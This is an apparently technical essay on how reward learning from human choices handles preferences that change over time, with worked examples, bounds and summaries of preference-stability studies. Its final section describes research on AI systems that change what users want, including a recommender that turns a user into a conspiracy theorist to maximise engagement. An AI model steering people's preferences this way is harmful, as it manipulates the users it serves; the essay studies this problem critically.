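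where λ is the strength of the penalty, v describes how complex the class of policies is, and n is the number of comparisons. The bound assumes that no policy under consideration makes any answer vastly more likely than the reference policy does. Because the two errors multiply, the last term vanishes if either estimate is correct. In a test on film reviews, the estimated win rate became accurate with enough data when one of the two was right, but hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons when both were wrong.

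A second theorem by Xu and colleagues bounds the loss of true reward but assumes the Bradley-Terry model is correct. For ordinary RLHF, the bound contains the average error in the raw reward values, which can be nonzero even when the inferred and true rewards are policy-equivalent.

Maximizing the win rate in the first theorem is different from maximizing total reward, even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Always giving answer A, which is better than the baseline by 1, wins 73% of the time against the baseline. Giving answer B 30% of the time and the baseline otherwise earns more reward on average but wins only 64% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The best single answer to each prompt is the same under both goals, but a policy that has to mix answers can have a higher win rate and a lower total reward than another policy, or the reverse.

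## Preferences that changed after the data were collected

A learner might record the commuter's purchases in March and use the inferred reward in October. Suppose coffee, tea and juice were worth 1, 0.8 and 0 to her in March, but 0.8, 1 and 0 by October. Even if the learner's model of her behaviour was exactly right in March, an assistant that relies on the inferred reward in October will bring her coffee when she would prefer tea. This is the simplest form of drift, because her reward changes only after the learner has collected its data.

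The general test for a harmless error, g = f ∘ t, doesn't mention time, but it covers this case. Take the October reward as the true one, and let t be the map from each person's later reward back to her earlier one. The behaviour on record is then

f(R_earlier) = f(t(R_later)),

so the true behavioural model, which connects what she wants now to what she did then, is g = f ∘ t. If t moves no reward further than ε, the inferred reward is within ε of the later one. For the Boltzmann-rational and entropy models, the error is exactly the distance her reward has moved, since the inferred reward is at a STARC distance of zero from the earlier one. If the model was already wrong in March, the two errors can partly cancel, but at worst they add up.

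Given soundness, this means that worst-case regret is at most U × ε, as a share of the gap between her best and worst policies. With three options and a single state, U can be as low as 4/√3, or about 2.31. Swapping coffee and tea gives a distance of 0.19, so the bound is 44%, compared with an actual worst case of 36%.

### What each kind of change costs

The loss depends on how the change affects her ranking of policies. In each row of the table, her reward was (1, 0.8, 0) when the learner collected its data.

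| Change | Later reward | STARC distance | Loss from still buying coffee | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cares twice as much about every drink | (2, 1.6, 0) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Every drink is worth 0.5 more | (1.5, 1.3, 0.5) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| She likes tea less | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.17 | 0% | 30% |
| Coffee and tea swap places | (0.8, 1, 0) | 0.19 | 20% | 36% |
| Coffee and juice swap places | (0, 0.8, 1) | 0.94 | 100% | 100% |
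| Every preference reverses | (−1, −0.8, 0) | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The first change affects only the strength of her preferences. With β = 1, she would buy coffee on 55% of mornings instead of 46%, but the old reward still ranks every policy correctly. The second change amounts to potential shaping, so optimising the old reward causes no loss there either.

The other changes alter the direction of her reward, and each produces an error equal to its STARC distance. When she likes tea less, she still prefers coffee to tea and tea to juice, so an assistant that can always buy coffee loses nothing. But under the old reward, tea is worth the same as a gamble with an 80% chance of coffee and a 20% chance of juice, although the gamble is now worth 0.3 more to her.

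If she had preferences in March but likes all three drinks equally by October, the distance is 0.5, but no choice of drink can disappoint her. The distance is also 0.5 if she had no preferences in March and has developed some by October, but then the data give no information about what she now wants.

All of this assumes that only the reward has changed. The guarantee no longer holds if the commuter has also become more patient, or if the odds of making her connection have changed.

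### People who change in different ways

The theorem requires t to be a function, so t must map each later reward to a single earlier one. Suppose two commuters both had the reward (1, 0.8, 0) in March, but only one has since switched to tea. The learner infers the same reward for both, so the inferred rewards don't show which commuter has changed. The theorem still applies, because t can map two later rewards to the same earlier one. The error for each commuter is the distance between her March reward and her current one.

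Two people who want the same thing now may have wanted different things when the data were collected. For example, one may have always preferred tea, while the other switched from coffee. The model g would then have to map one reward to two policies, which a function can't do.

Skalse and Abate describe a way to handle models that allow several policies for one reward. Let G(R) be the set of policies that someone with the reward R might follow. They count f as robust to G if it is robust to every ordinary model g that picks one policy from each set. In the case of drift, G(R) contains the behaviour of everyone whose reward later became R, and each way of picking corresponds to a different t. If nobody's reward has moved further than ε, every such t stays within ε, so the guarantee still holds. The change can therefore depend on an illness, an advertisement or a friend's advice, as long as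 it is no larger than ε. They also consider a model that returns the whole set of policies, but they find it less satisfactory because a learner usually sees only one of them.

The repair does not limit the size of the change, and ε has to be large enough for every person. A single person who reverses all her preferences raises it to 1. A small change that is the same for everyone can raise it almost as much. If juice becomes worth 0.02 more to every customer, the commuter's reward moves by only 0.002. But for a customer who valued the drinks at 0.01, 0.008 and 0, juice becomes the favourite, and her reward moves by 0.99.

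A useful bound therefore needs either a minimum strength of preference or a weaker guarantee. For example, if the preferences of 90% of people have changed by at most 0.1, the error is at most 0.1 for those people, and the bound does not cover the rest.

### Which moment's reward is the target

So far the target has been the later reward, but the mathematics also allows other targets. If the assistant should serve the preferences the commuter had in March, the inferred reward is still correct despite the drift. If it should serve the average of the March and later rewards, (0.9, 0.9, 0), the error is 0.09, compared with 0.19 when the target is the later reward.

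Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, raise this question about moral preferences. In several sessions over a period of days, they asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. Their earlier answers are probably the better guide if they were tired, and their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

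In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next. But someone who calls capital punishment immoral one day and acceptable the next, without having learned anything new, seems inconsistent. They add that philosophers would probably welcome a change of mind made for good reasons.

The later reward is the natural target for preferences about drinks. But when a person changes her mind about a decision involving kidneys, somebody has to judge whether she had a good reason, and they can't determine that from a distance between rewards.

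### Asking the same question again

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani et al., 2024) measured how much people's preferences change by having them choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared every time, with the patients and their features in a new order. In the larger of the two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on the three easy repeated pairs and 12 to 14% of the time on the three controversial ones.

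These figures are not quite reversal rates. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time. If the instability comes from a few people who choose almost at random while everyone else always gives the same answer, the average reversal rate is closer to 14%.

Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions about two days apart. Instability ranged from 6 to 20% and was higher for pairs with more considerations on both sides.

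Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured reversals directly by giving 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then repeating the dilemmas six to eight days later with new names for the characters. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". About half the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint (8 to 20% depending on the dilemma). Those that crossed moved by 3.6 points on average, so most were more than small shifts around the midpoint.

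Judgements about language models may be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own questions. In each pair, the model had used personal information about them for only one answer. Three days later they judged 75 of these pairs again and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but developers use comparisons of this kind to train reward models.

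The strength of a preference seems to change more easily than its direction. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same answer when asked again whether they would want a test, but only 25 of the 43 who also said what they would pay chose the same price band. If the only options are to have the test or not, this change in strength doesn't affect the choice. If an assistant has to weigh the test against other uses of the person's money, the change can reverse which option the person prefers.

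### Reversals without a change of mind

A reversal rate can't be read as ε, because people who choose noisily contradict themselves even when their preferences stay the same. A Boltzmann-rational customer with β = 1, whose reward for coffee is 2 higher than for tea, chooses coffee 88% of the time. Even if her reward doesn't change, her choices on two occasions will differ 21% of the time.

A simple model shows how the two causes mix. Suppose people choose between two options, and each answer has the same chance q of going against the person's current preference. Two answers under an unchanged preference then differ with probability n = 2q(1 − q). If a share r of people reverse their preference between sessions, the observed reversal rate is

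n(1 − r) + (1 − n)r = n + r(1 − 2n).

A rate of 14% could mean that nobody's preference changed and 7.6% of answers were mistakes, or that nobody made a mistake and 14% of people reversed their preference. With two options, a reversal is a STARC distance of 1, so ε is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Repeating a question within a session helps separate the two, because people have less time to change their minds. If answers differ 10% of the time within a session and 14% of the time between sessions, the formula gives r = 5%. This estimate is too high if people remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes n look smaller than it is. Both kidney studies included repeats within sessions, but their main figures combine these repeats with ones from different days.

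Noise can account for a lot of inconsistency in people's choices. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, only 57.9% of choices matched when participants repeated a choice task, but the overall share choosing each option hardly changed. Real changes in preference could also produce this pattern if they cancelled out, but noise is a simpler explanation.

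The amount of noise in people's choices can also change. *Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain* compared patients' estimated preferences three months apart and found a weak rank correlation of 0.37. Over the same period, white patients' choices became less random and African-American patients' choices became more random. A Boltzmann-rational model represents this as a change in β. A lower β makes answers less repeatable but doesn't alter the ranking of policies.

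Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers were least stable when a Bradley-Terry model of their other choices gave the two patients similar priority. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, since participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Some may have been indifferent between the patients, in which case their preferences never changed. Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is not just random noise, partly because it is higher in difficult cases. But constant noise in a Bradley-Terry model would produce the same pattern, because choice probabilities approach 50% as the options become closer in value.

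A reversal rate that rises with the time between choices is a better sign of drift, because constant noise would produce the same rate however long the gap. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, people choosing between snacks were less likely to repeat a choice when more trials had passed since they made it, even within one session. Memory of recent choices might explain part of this.

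Keswani and colleagues looked for a similar trend by fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Agreement between a person's models fell as the time between sessions grew, but only weakly (rank correlation −0.12). For people whose answers and models were both relatively unstable, prediction errors also rose with the number of choices since training in three of four tests. Both results point to some real drift. Their measure of the total change in the weight people gave each feature is less informative, because it adds up squared changes from session to session and would grow from noise alone.

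Boerstler and colleagues checked how much disagreement comes from the fitting itself. Two models of the same person, fitted to answers from different sessions, agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Models fitted in the same way to answers generated by a fixed rule agreed on about 88%. More than half of the disagreement would therefore appear even if people were perfectly consistent. The remaining eight points or so could be drift or noise in people's answers, since the fixed rule has neither.

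Even a genuine reversal doesn't show how much the reward has changed. If a customer's reward changes from (1, 0.98, 0) to (0.98, 1, 0), she switches from coffee to tea, but the STARC distance is only 0.02. If it changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), she makes the same switch and the distance is 0.87. To estimate ε, researchers would have to fit a reward to each session and measure the distance between the two rewards. They could compare that distance with the distance for simulated people who are equally noisy but whose preferences never change. The time between sessions would also need to match the time between collecting real data and using it, which may be much longer than the days or weeks in most of these studies.

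## Data collected while preferences were changing

A record covering several months may mix preferences the commuter held at different times. Suppose coffee, tea and juice are worth 2, 1 and 0 to her during the first half of the record, and 0, 1 and 2 during the second. With β = 1, she buys them on 67%, 24% and 9% of mornings in the first half, and on 9%, 24% and 67% in the second. A learner that assumes one fixed reward fits only the overall shares, 38%, 24% and 38%, and infers rewards of 0.43, 0 and 0.43. It ranks tea last, although tea was her second choice in both halves.

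The inferred reward is at a STARC distance of 0.71 from both true rewards. It treats coffee and juice as equally good, so an assistant relying on it could bring her coffee every day in the second half, when coffee is the worst choice. Some error is unavoidable because the two true rewards are opposites, at distance 1 from each other, so any single reward is at least 0.5 from one of them. But a learner that concluded she had no preferences would be 0.5 from each, which is closer than the reward inferred from the pooled data.

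Tea comes last because the learner's ranking depends on choice probabilities averaged over both halves. The odds of coffee against tea are 2.72 to 1 in the first half and 0.37 to 1 in the second. Tea's share is the same in both halves, so the overall odds are the average, 1.54 to 1, and the logarithm of 1.54 is 0.43. A drink whose value changes therefore looks better than one whose value stays constant. If tea were worth 1.4 throughout, it would have the highest average value of the three (the others average 1), and the learner would still rank it last.

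The arithmetic is the same as for judges who want different things, except that one person's choices come in an order, which a learner could use. In an environment with several states, the learner sees

π̄(a | s) = Σ dₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) / Σ dₜ(s),

where πₜ is her policy in period t, dₜ(s) is how often she was in state s during that period, and both sums run over the periods. Each state's data lean towards the period in which she visited it most. If she mostly took the junction route in spring and the direct train in autumn, the learner combines her spring behaviour at the junction with her autumn behaviour on the train.

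### Small changes roughly average out

Pooling does much less harm when the change is small. Suppose her reward moves from (1, 0.8, 0) to (0.8, 1, 0) halfway through the record. The learner infers about (0.9, 0.9, 0), the average of the two. This estimate is 0.09 from her current reward, whereas one based only on data from before the change would be 0.19 away.

For small changes in a single state with β = 1, the inferred value of option i is approximately

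(average value of i) + ½ × average of (hᵢ − h̄)²,

up to a constant shared by all the options. Here hᵢ is how far the option's value is from its average at a given moment, and h̄ is the mean of these deviations, weighted by how often she picks each option. The extra term depends on the square of the change, so halving the change makes it four times smaller.

With two options, the learner infers only the difference in reward between them. In both rows of this table, the average difference is 1, and each value accounts for half the data.

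| Gap in favour of coffee | Coffee's share in each half | Overall share | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, then 0.8 | 77%, then 69% | 72.9% | 0.99 |
| 4, then −2 | 98%, then 12% | 55.1% | 0.20 |

The learner misses most of the average preference when the change is large, because the share of coffee choices can't rise much above 98% however strong the preference becomes. The inferred preference can even have the wrong sign. If the gap is 5 in favour of coffee for 30% of the record and 1 in favour of tea for the rest, the average is 0.8 in favour of coffee, but the learner infers a slight preference for tea.

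If a person's preferences change slightly while the data is being collected, the error in the inferred reward is tiny, provided the assistant should serve her average preferences over that period. If it should serve her current preferences, the error is roughly the distance between those and the average, and no improvement in the behavioural model removes it.

### Which guarantees survive

None of the existing bounds was designed for this case. Skalse and Abate suggest extending their theory to hyperbolic discounting, risk aversion, several agents and finite data, among other things, but not to changing preferences. Their general test still applies, with t now mapping her current reward to the reward the learner infers from the pooled record. However, ε has to be at least 0.71 to cover the first example, so the theorem describes the error without limiting it.

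The results about optimal policies are more useful. If a person is Boltzmann-rational at every moment and her best actions in each state never change, those actions are the most likely ones in every period and also in the pooled data. A Boltzmann learner will therefore identify her optimal policies correctly. This holds whenever only the strength of her preferences changes, and also when a commuter goes off tea but still likes coffee best.

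The learner may get the full ordering wrong even if only the strength of her preferences changes. Suppose she comes to care ten times as much halfway through the record, so her reward changes from (1, 0.8, 0) to (10, 8, 0). The learner would infer the right ordering from either half alone. From both halves together it infers about (2.07, 1.08, 0), which puts tea at 52% of the value of coffee instead of 80%. The STARC distance is 0.16. A wrong β is harmless when one β applies to the whole record, but a mixture of two noise levels isn't the Boltzmann policy for any rescaled version of her reward.

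A small drift in preferences is a δ-perturbation, so again there is no worst-case guarantee when the person is nearly indifferent between options. For example, if a customer's reward changes from (0.01, 0.008, 0) to its negative and 60% of the data comes from before the change, the learner infers almost exactly the reverse of what she now wants.

A minimum strength of preference helps again. Suppose there are two options, β = 1, and she now prefers one of them by a. She may have preferred the other before, by any amount. With unlimited data, the learner still gets her current preference the right way round if the share of the record from before the change is below

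(1 − e⁻ᵃ) / 2.

| Current preference a | Old data the learner can tolerate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 31.6% |
| 2 | 43.2% |

The limit exists because even the strongest old preference can only push a share to 0% or 100%. The limit is always below 50%, because if half the record is out of date, a strong enough old preference can always outweigh the current one.

Hong and colleagues' bound on the average error can also hold when preferences drift slightly. They assume that the person's behaviour is log-concave, but with unlimited data their proof needs only the learner's model to be log-concave. The bound therefore still holds for behaviour pooled over a change in preferences, which usually isn't log-concave. For example, if half the data dates from when a person liked coffee, coffee's overall share of her choices can't fall below half its old level, however much she comes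 to prefer tea. Its log-probability therefore flattens out where log-concavity requires it to curve downwards.

In the small example, the gap is now 0.8 and the learner's allowed range for it is −2 to 2. The model predicts a coffee share of 69.0% and the recorded share is 72.9%, which gives a bound of 0.27 on the error. The actual error is 0.19. In the large example, the gap is now −2, and a symmetric allowed range must run at least from −4 to 4. The bound for that range is 7.8, but every value in the range is already within 6 of the truth, so the bound is uninformative when drift is large.

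### Demonstrators who are still learning

In the nearest published experiment, Hong and colleagues studied demonstrators who were still learning. They again used Lunar Lander with continuous controls, but varied how much training the simulated pilots had received, from very little to enough for near-optimal flying. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad rose with the divergence between the pilot's policy and the near-optimal policy that the reward-learning algorithm assumed, but less than proportionally, as with the other biases.

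This result has limited relevance to drift. Each pilot's skill and the pad's position stayed the same while the researchers collected the data, so the experiment compared pilots of different skill without testing a change in preferences. A test of drift would move the pad partway through the recording and keep the pilot's skill constant.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses data from an agent whose policy changes during the recording. The method takes a few trajectories from different points in the agent's training, fits a set of policies to them, and uses these policies to estimate the reward. The policy changes are useful because the reward stays the same, so every stage of training is evidence about it. When the reward itself changes, the early data are evidence about something the person may no longer want.

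### Why a good fit gives no warning

A Boltzmann learner that can choose every entry of the reward can fit a fixed reward to data from both periods, so the quality of the fit never shows that preferences changed. Skalse and Abate point out that the Boltzmann-rational model can reproduce any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and an average of Boltzmann policies is such a policy. The reward (0.43, 0, 0.43) reproduces the shares of 38%, 24% and 38% exactly. Checking the model on a random tenth of the record won't help, because that tenth mixes the two periods in the same proportions.

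A more restricted learner might fit the data badly enough to reveal a problem. If it assumed that tea's value was always halfway between the values of the other two drinks, no reward it allowed would fit the pooled shares, and its best fit would predict a third for each drink. But the misfit alone wouldn't be enough to determine whether her preferences had changed or the assumption was wrong.

Comparing early purchases with late ones is a better check. In the first example, coffee's share falls from 67% to 9%, which would be obvious within a few weeks. When it falls only from 77% to 69%, the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 250 purchases in each half. The most damaging changes are usually the easiest to detect, provided that the purchases are dated. The exception is when a person is nearly indifferent between the options, because even a complete reversal of their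 preference then barely changes what they buy.

Even a clear change in behaviour doesn't prove that preferences have changed. The fall from 77% to 69% could mean that she now prefers coffee by 0.8 instead of 1.2. It could equally mean that she has preferred it by 1 all along and that her β has fallen from 1.2 to 0.8. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the general version of this for the entropy model, using a result by Cao and colleagues. For any policy π that changes over time, and any function ν of time and state that is zero at the end, the reward

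rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) − γ E[νₜ₊₁(s′)] + νₜ(s)

produces exactly that policy. A changing reward can therefore explain any change in behaviour, including changes that come from fatigue or growing skill. The free choice of ν is potential shaping with a potential that can differ at every step, so letting the reward change also adds to the ordinary ambiguity.

### Making the date part of the state

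Including the date in the state formally brings drift back within the theory, because "at the kiosk in March" and "at the kiosk in October" become different states. The commuter then has one unchanging reward function that gives coffee different values in different months. Her policy is also stationary, and all the theorems apply.

Even if rewards can depend on the date, a learner that assumes fixed preferences allows only those that ignore it. When preferences change, the true reward isn't among them. Skalse and Abate's results for restricted sets of rewards require the true reward to be in the set, so the guarantee still fails. The error then comes from the restriction on rewards, even if the behavioural model is exactly right.

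The reformulation provides a way to measure the error without choosing one moment as the target. Treating the two halves of the record as two states gives a STARC distance of 0.71 again in the first example. In the two-option examples, the distance is 0.10 when the gap falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and 0.58 when the gap falls from 4 to −2. No reward that ignores the date can have a distance below 0.10 in the milder case, because that is how much of the true reward depends on the date.

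A learner could instead allow the reward to depend on the date in any way. The true reward would then be in the set of candidates, but each state would have almost no data, since the commuter passes through each morning only once. The record would also contain nothing about next month, when the assistant will use the reward. The learner therefore has to assume something about how preferences change.

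### Inferring a reward that changes

Most methods for inferring a changing reward assume that it changes smoothly or rarely, or that it combines a few fixed components. An early example for animal behaviour is dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, which Ashwood, Jha and Pillow proposed in 2022. According to *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), the method accounts for goals that shift with fatigue, satiation and curiosity by building the animal's reward from a small number of "goal maps". Each map assigns a value to every place, and its weight varies smoothly over time. A thirsty mouse might give most weight to a map centred on the water, then less as it drinks. The 2023 paper proposes an alternative in which the animal switches abruptly between goals.

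*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also recovers reward weights that vary over time, after breaking behaviour into recurring patterns. It applies the approach to mice in a maze and mice moving freely, but recovers rewards only in its discrete experiments, because the calculation becomes intractable in continuous ones.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) tracks the reward as the data arrive. Many algorithms adjust their estimates by smaller and smaller steps, but this one keeps the step size constant so that new data never lose their influence. The analysis lets the reward jump at random according to a process that the algorithm is not given. Using constant steps is similar to throwing away old purchases at the kiosk, and it has a similar drawback. A learner that relies on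 the latest 100 mornings is less affected by drift, but its estimate of each share is typically off by up to five percentage points.

Shehab and colleagues look for the sequence of rewards that explains the behaviour with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record and finds the longest stretch that a single reward can explain. It then repeats the search from the point where that stretch begins, until it reaches the start of the record. They prove that no other explanation has fewer changes.

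Their experiments show that this can take millions of trajectories. In a five-by-five grid, they changed the reward at five random moments during 50 steps. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five switches. It also found them all from 8 million trajectories, but it found an average of only 3.5 from 1 million and 1.1 from 200,000. Each trajectory was a fresh run through the same 50 steps, with the switches at the same moments. Collecting even 200,000 such trajectories for the commuter would be impossible, because it would require that many identical people whose preferences all changed at the same times. The algorithm never found too many switches, so with too little data it tends to underestimate how often preferences changed. This is partly because the researchers used a cautious confidence level of 99.99%.

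In another experiment, the reward had two components, being at home and being at the water, and their weights drifted at random. Shehab and colleagues used several methods to infer a reward in an open grid, then tested the inferred rewards in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" squares that were hard to leave. The score measures how well each resulting policy predicts the behaviour of someone with the true reward, and values closer to zero are better.

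| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Shehab and colleagues' method | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, copied without inferring a reward | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Ashwood and colleagues' method | −1.355 | −1.278 |

In both grids, assuming a fixed reward gave worse predictions than copying the old behaviour. Allowing the reward to change didn't always help, since Ashwood and colleagues' method came last in the grid with barriers. The comparison may be a little unfair to that method, which Shehab and colleagues couldn't run on as many demonstrations because it scales poorly, although the drift did follow the kind of random walk that the method assumes. The score measures predictions of behaviour, so it doesn't show how far any inferred reward was from the true one.

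### Preferences that the assistant itself changes

So far the commuter's preferences have changed for reasons unrelated to the learner. But an assistant that acts on an inferred reward may change what the person wants. In that case the equation f(R_h) = g(R∗) no longer applies, because in it the true reward is fixed before the learner infers anything. Instead, the next true reward and the next round of data both depend on the last inferred reward.

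Suppose the commuter's reward is (0.8, 1, 0), but the learner relies on old data and infers (1, 0.8, 0). The assistant brings her coffee every morning, and after a few months she has grown used to it and values it at 1.1. A learner with fresh data now infers (1.1, 1, 0), and the error has fallen from 0.19 to zero. Any measure of error would show an improvement, but the original mistake of ranking coffee first became correct only because her preferences changed. A small distance between the inferred and true rewards is therefore weaker evidence of success when the assistant can influence the true reward.

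Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using what they call dynamic reward Markov decision processes. These add to the usual setup the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how she evaluates outcomes, including her beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can change this state. Carroll and colleagues assume that the reward function for each cognitive state is known, so the difficulties they find would remain even if inference were perfect.

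In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently hates them, so the system scores −100 for showing him the first one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at 100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement effectively pursue this objective.

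Including the person's cognitive state in the state, like the date, restores a single reward function only because someone has decided to evaluate each moment by what the person wants at that moment. The system converts Bob under that same objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that the formalism doesn't determine whose evaluation should count. They also show that the same mathematical structure can describe harmful influence in one scenario and welcome influence in another.

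Sticking to a person's initial reward avoids rewarding the system directly for changing that person's mind, but it can also keep harmful preferences in place. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward, it will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to lose interest. Relearning the reward from time to time may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same. The initial reward can even lead the system to change someone's preferences against their own interest. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he then finds that he hates the life.

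Planning over a shorter period is only a partial remedy. It prevents kinds of influence that take a long time to work or to yield reward. But it also leaves out long-term harms, as when a system recommends clickbait that gets attention today and destroys the user's trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious, one of their own proposals, allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, that rules out every policy except doing nothing.

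Their test for conflicting preferences is strict: preferences conflict unless one policy is optimal under all the reward functions. The commuter who moves between (1, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 1, 0) fails it just as Bob does, but much less is at stake, because buying coffee and tea equally often would give her only 10% less than the maximum under either reward. If doing nothing leaves her without a drink, worth 0, the cautious objective would allow the assistant to bring her either one, but wouldn't determine which.
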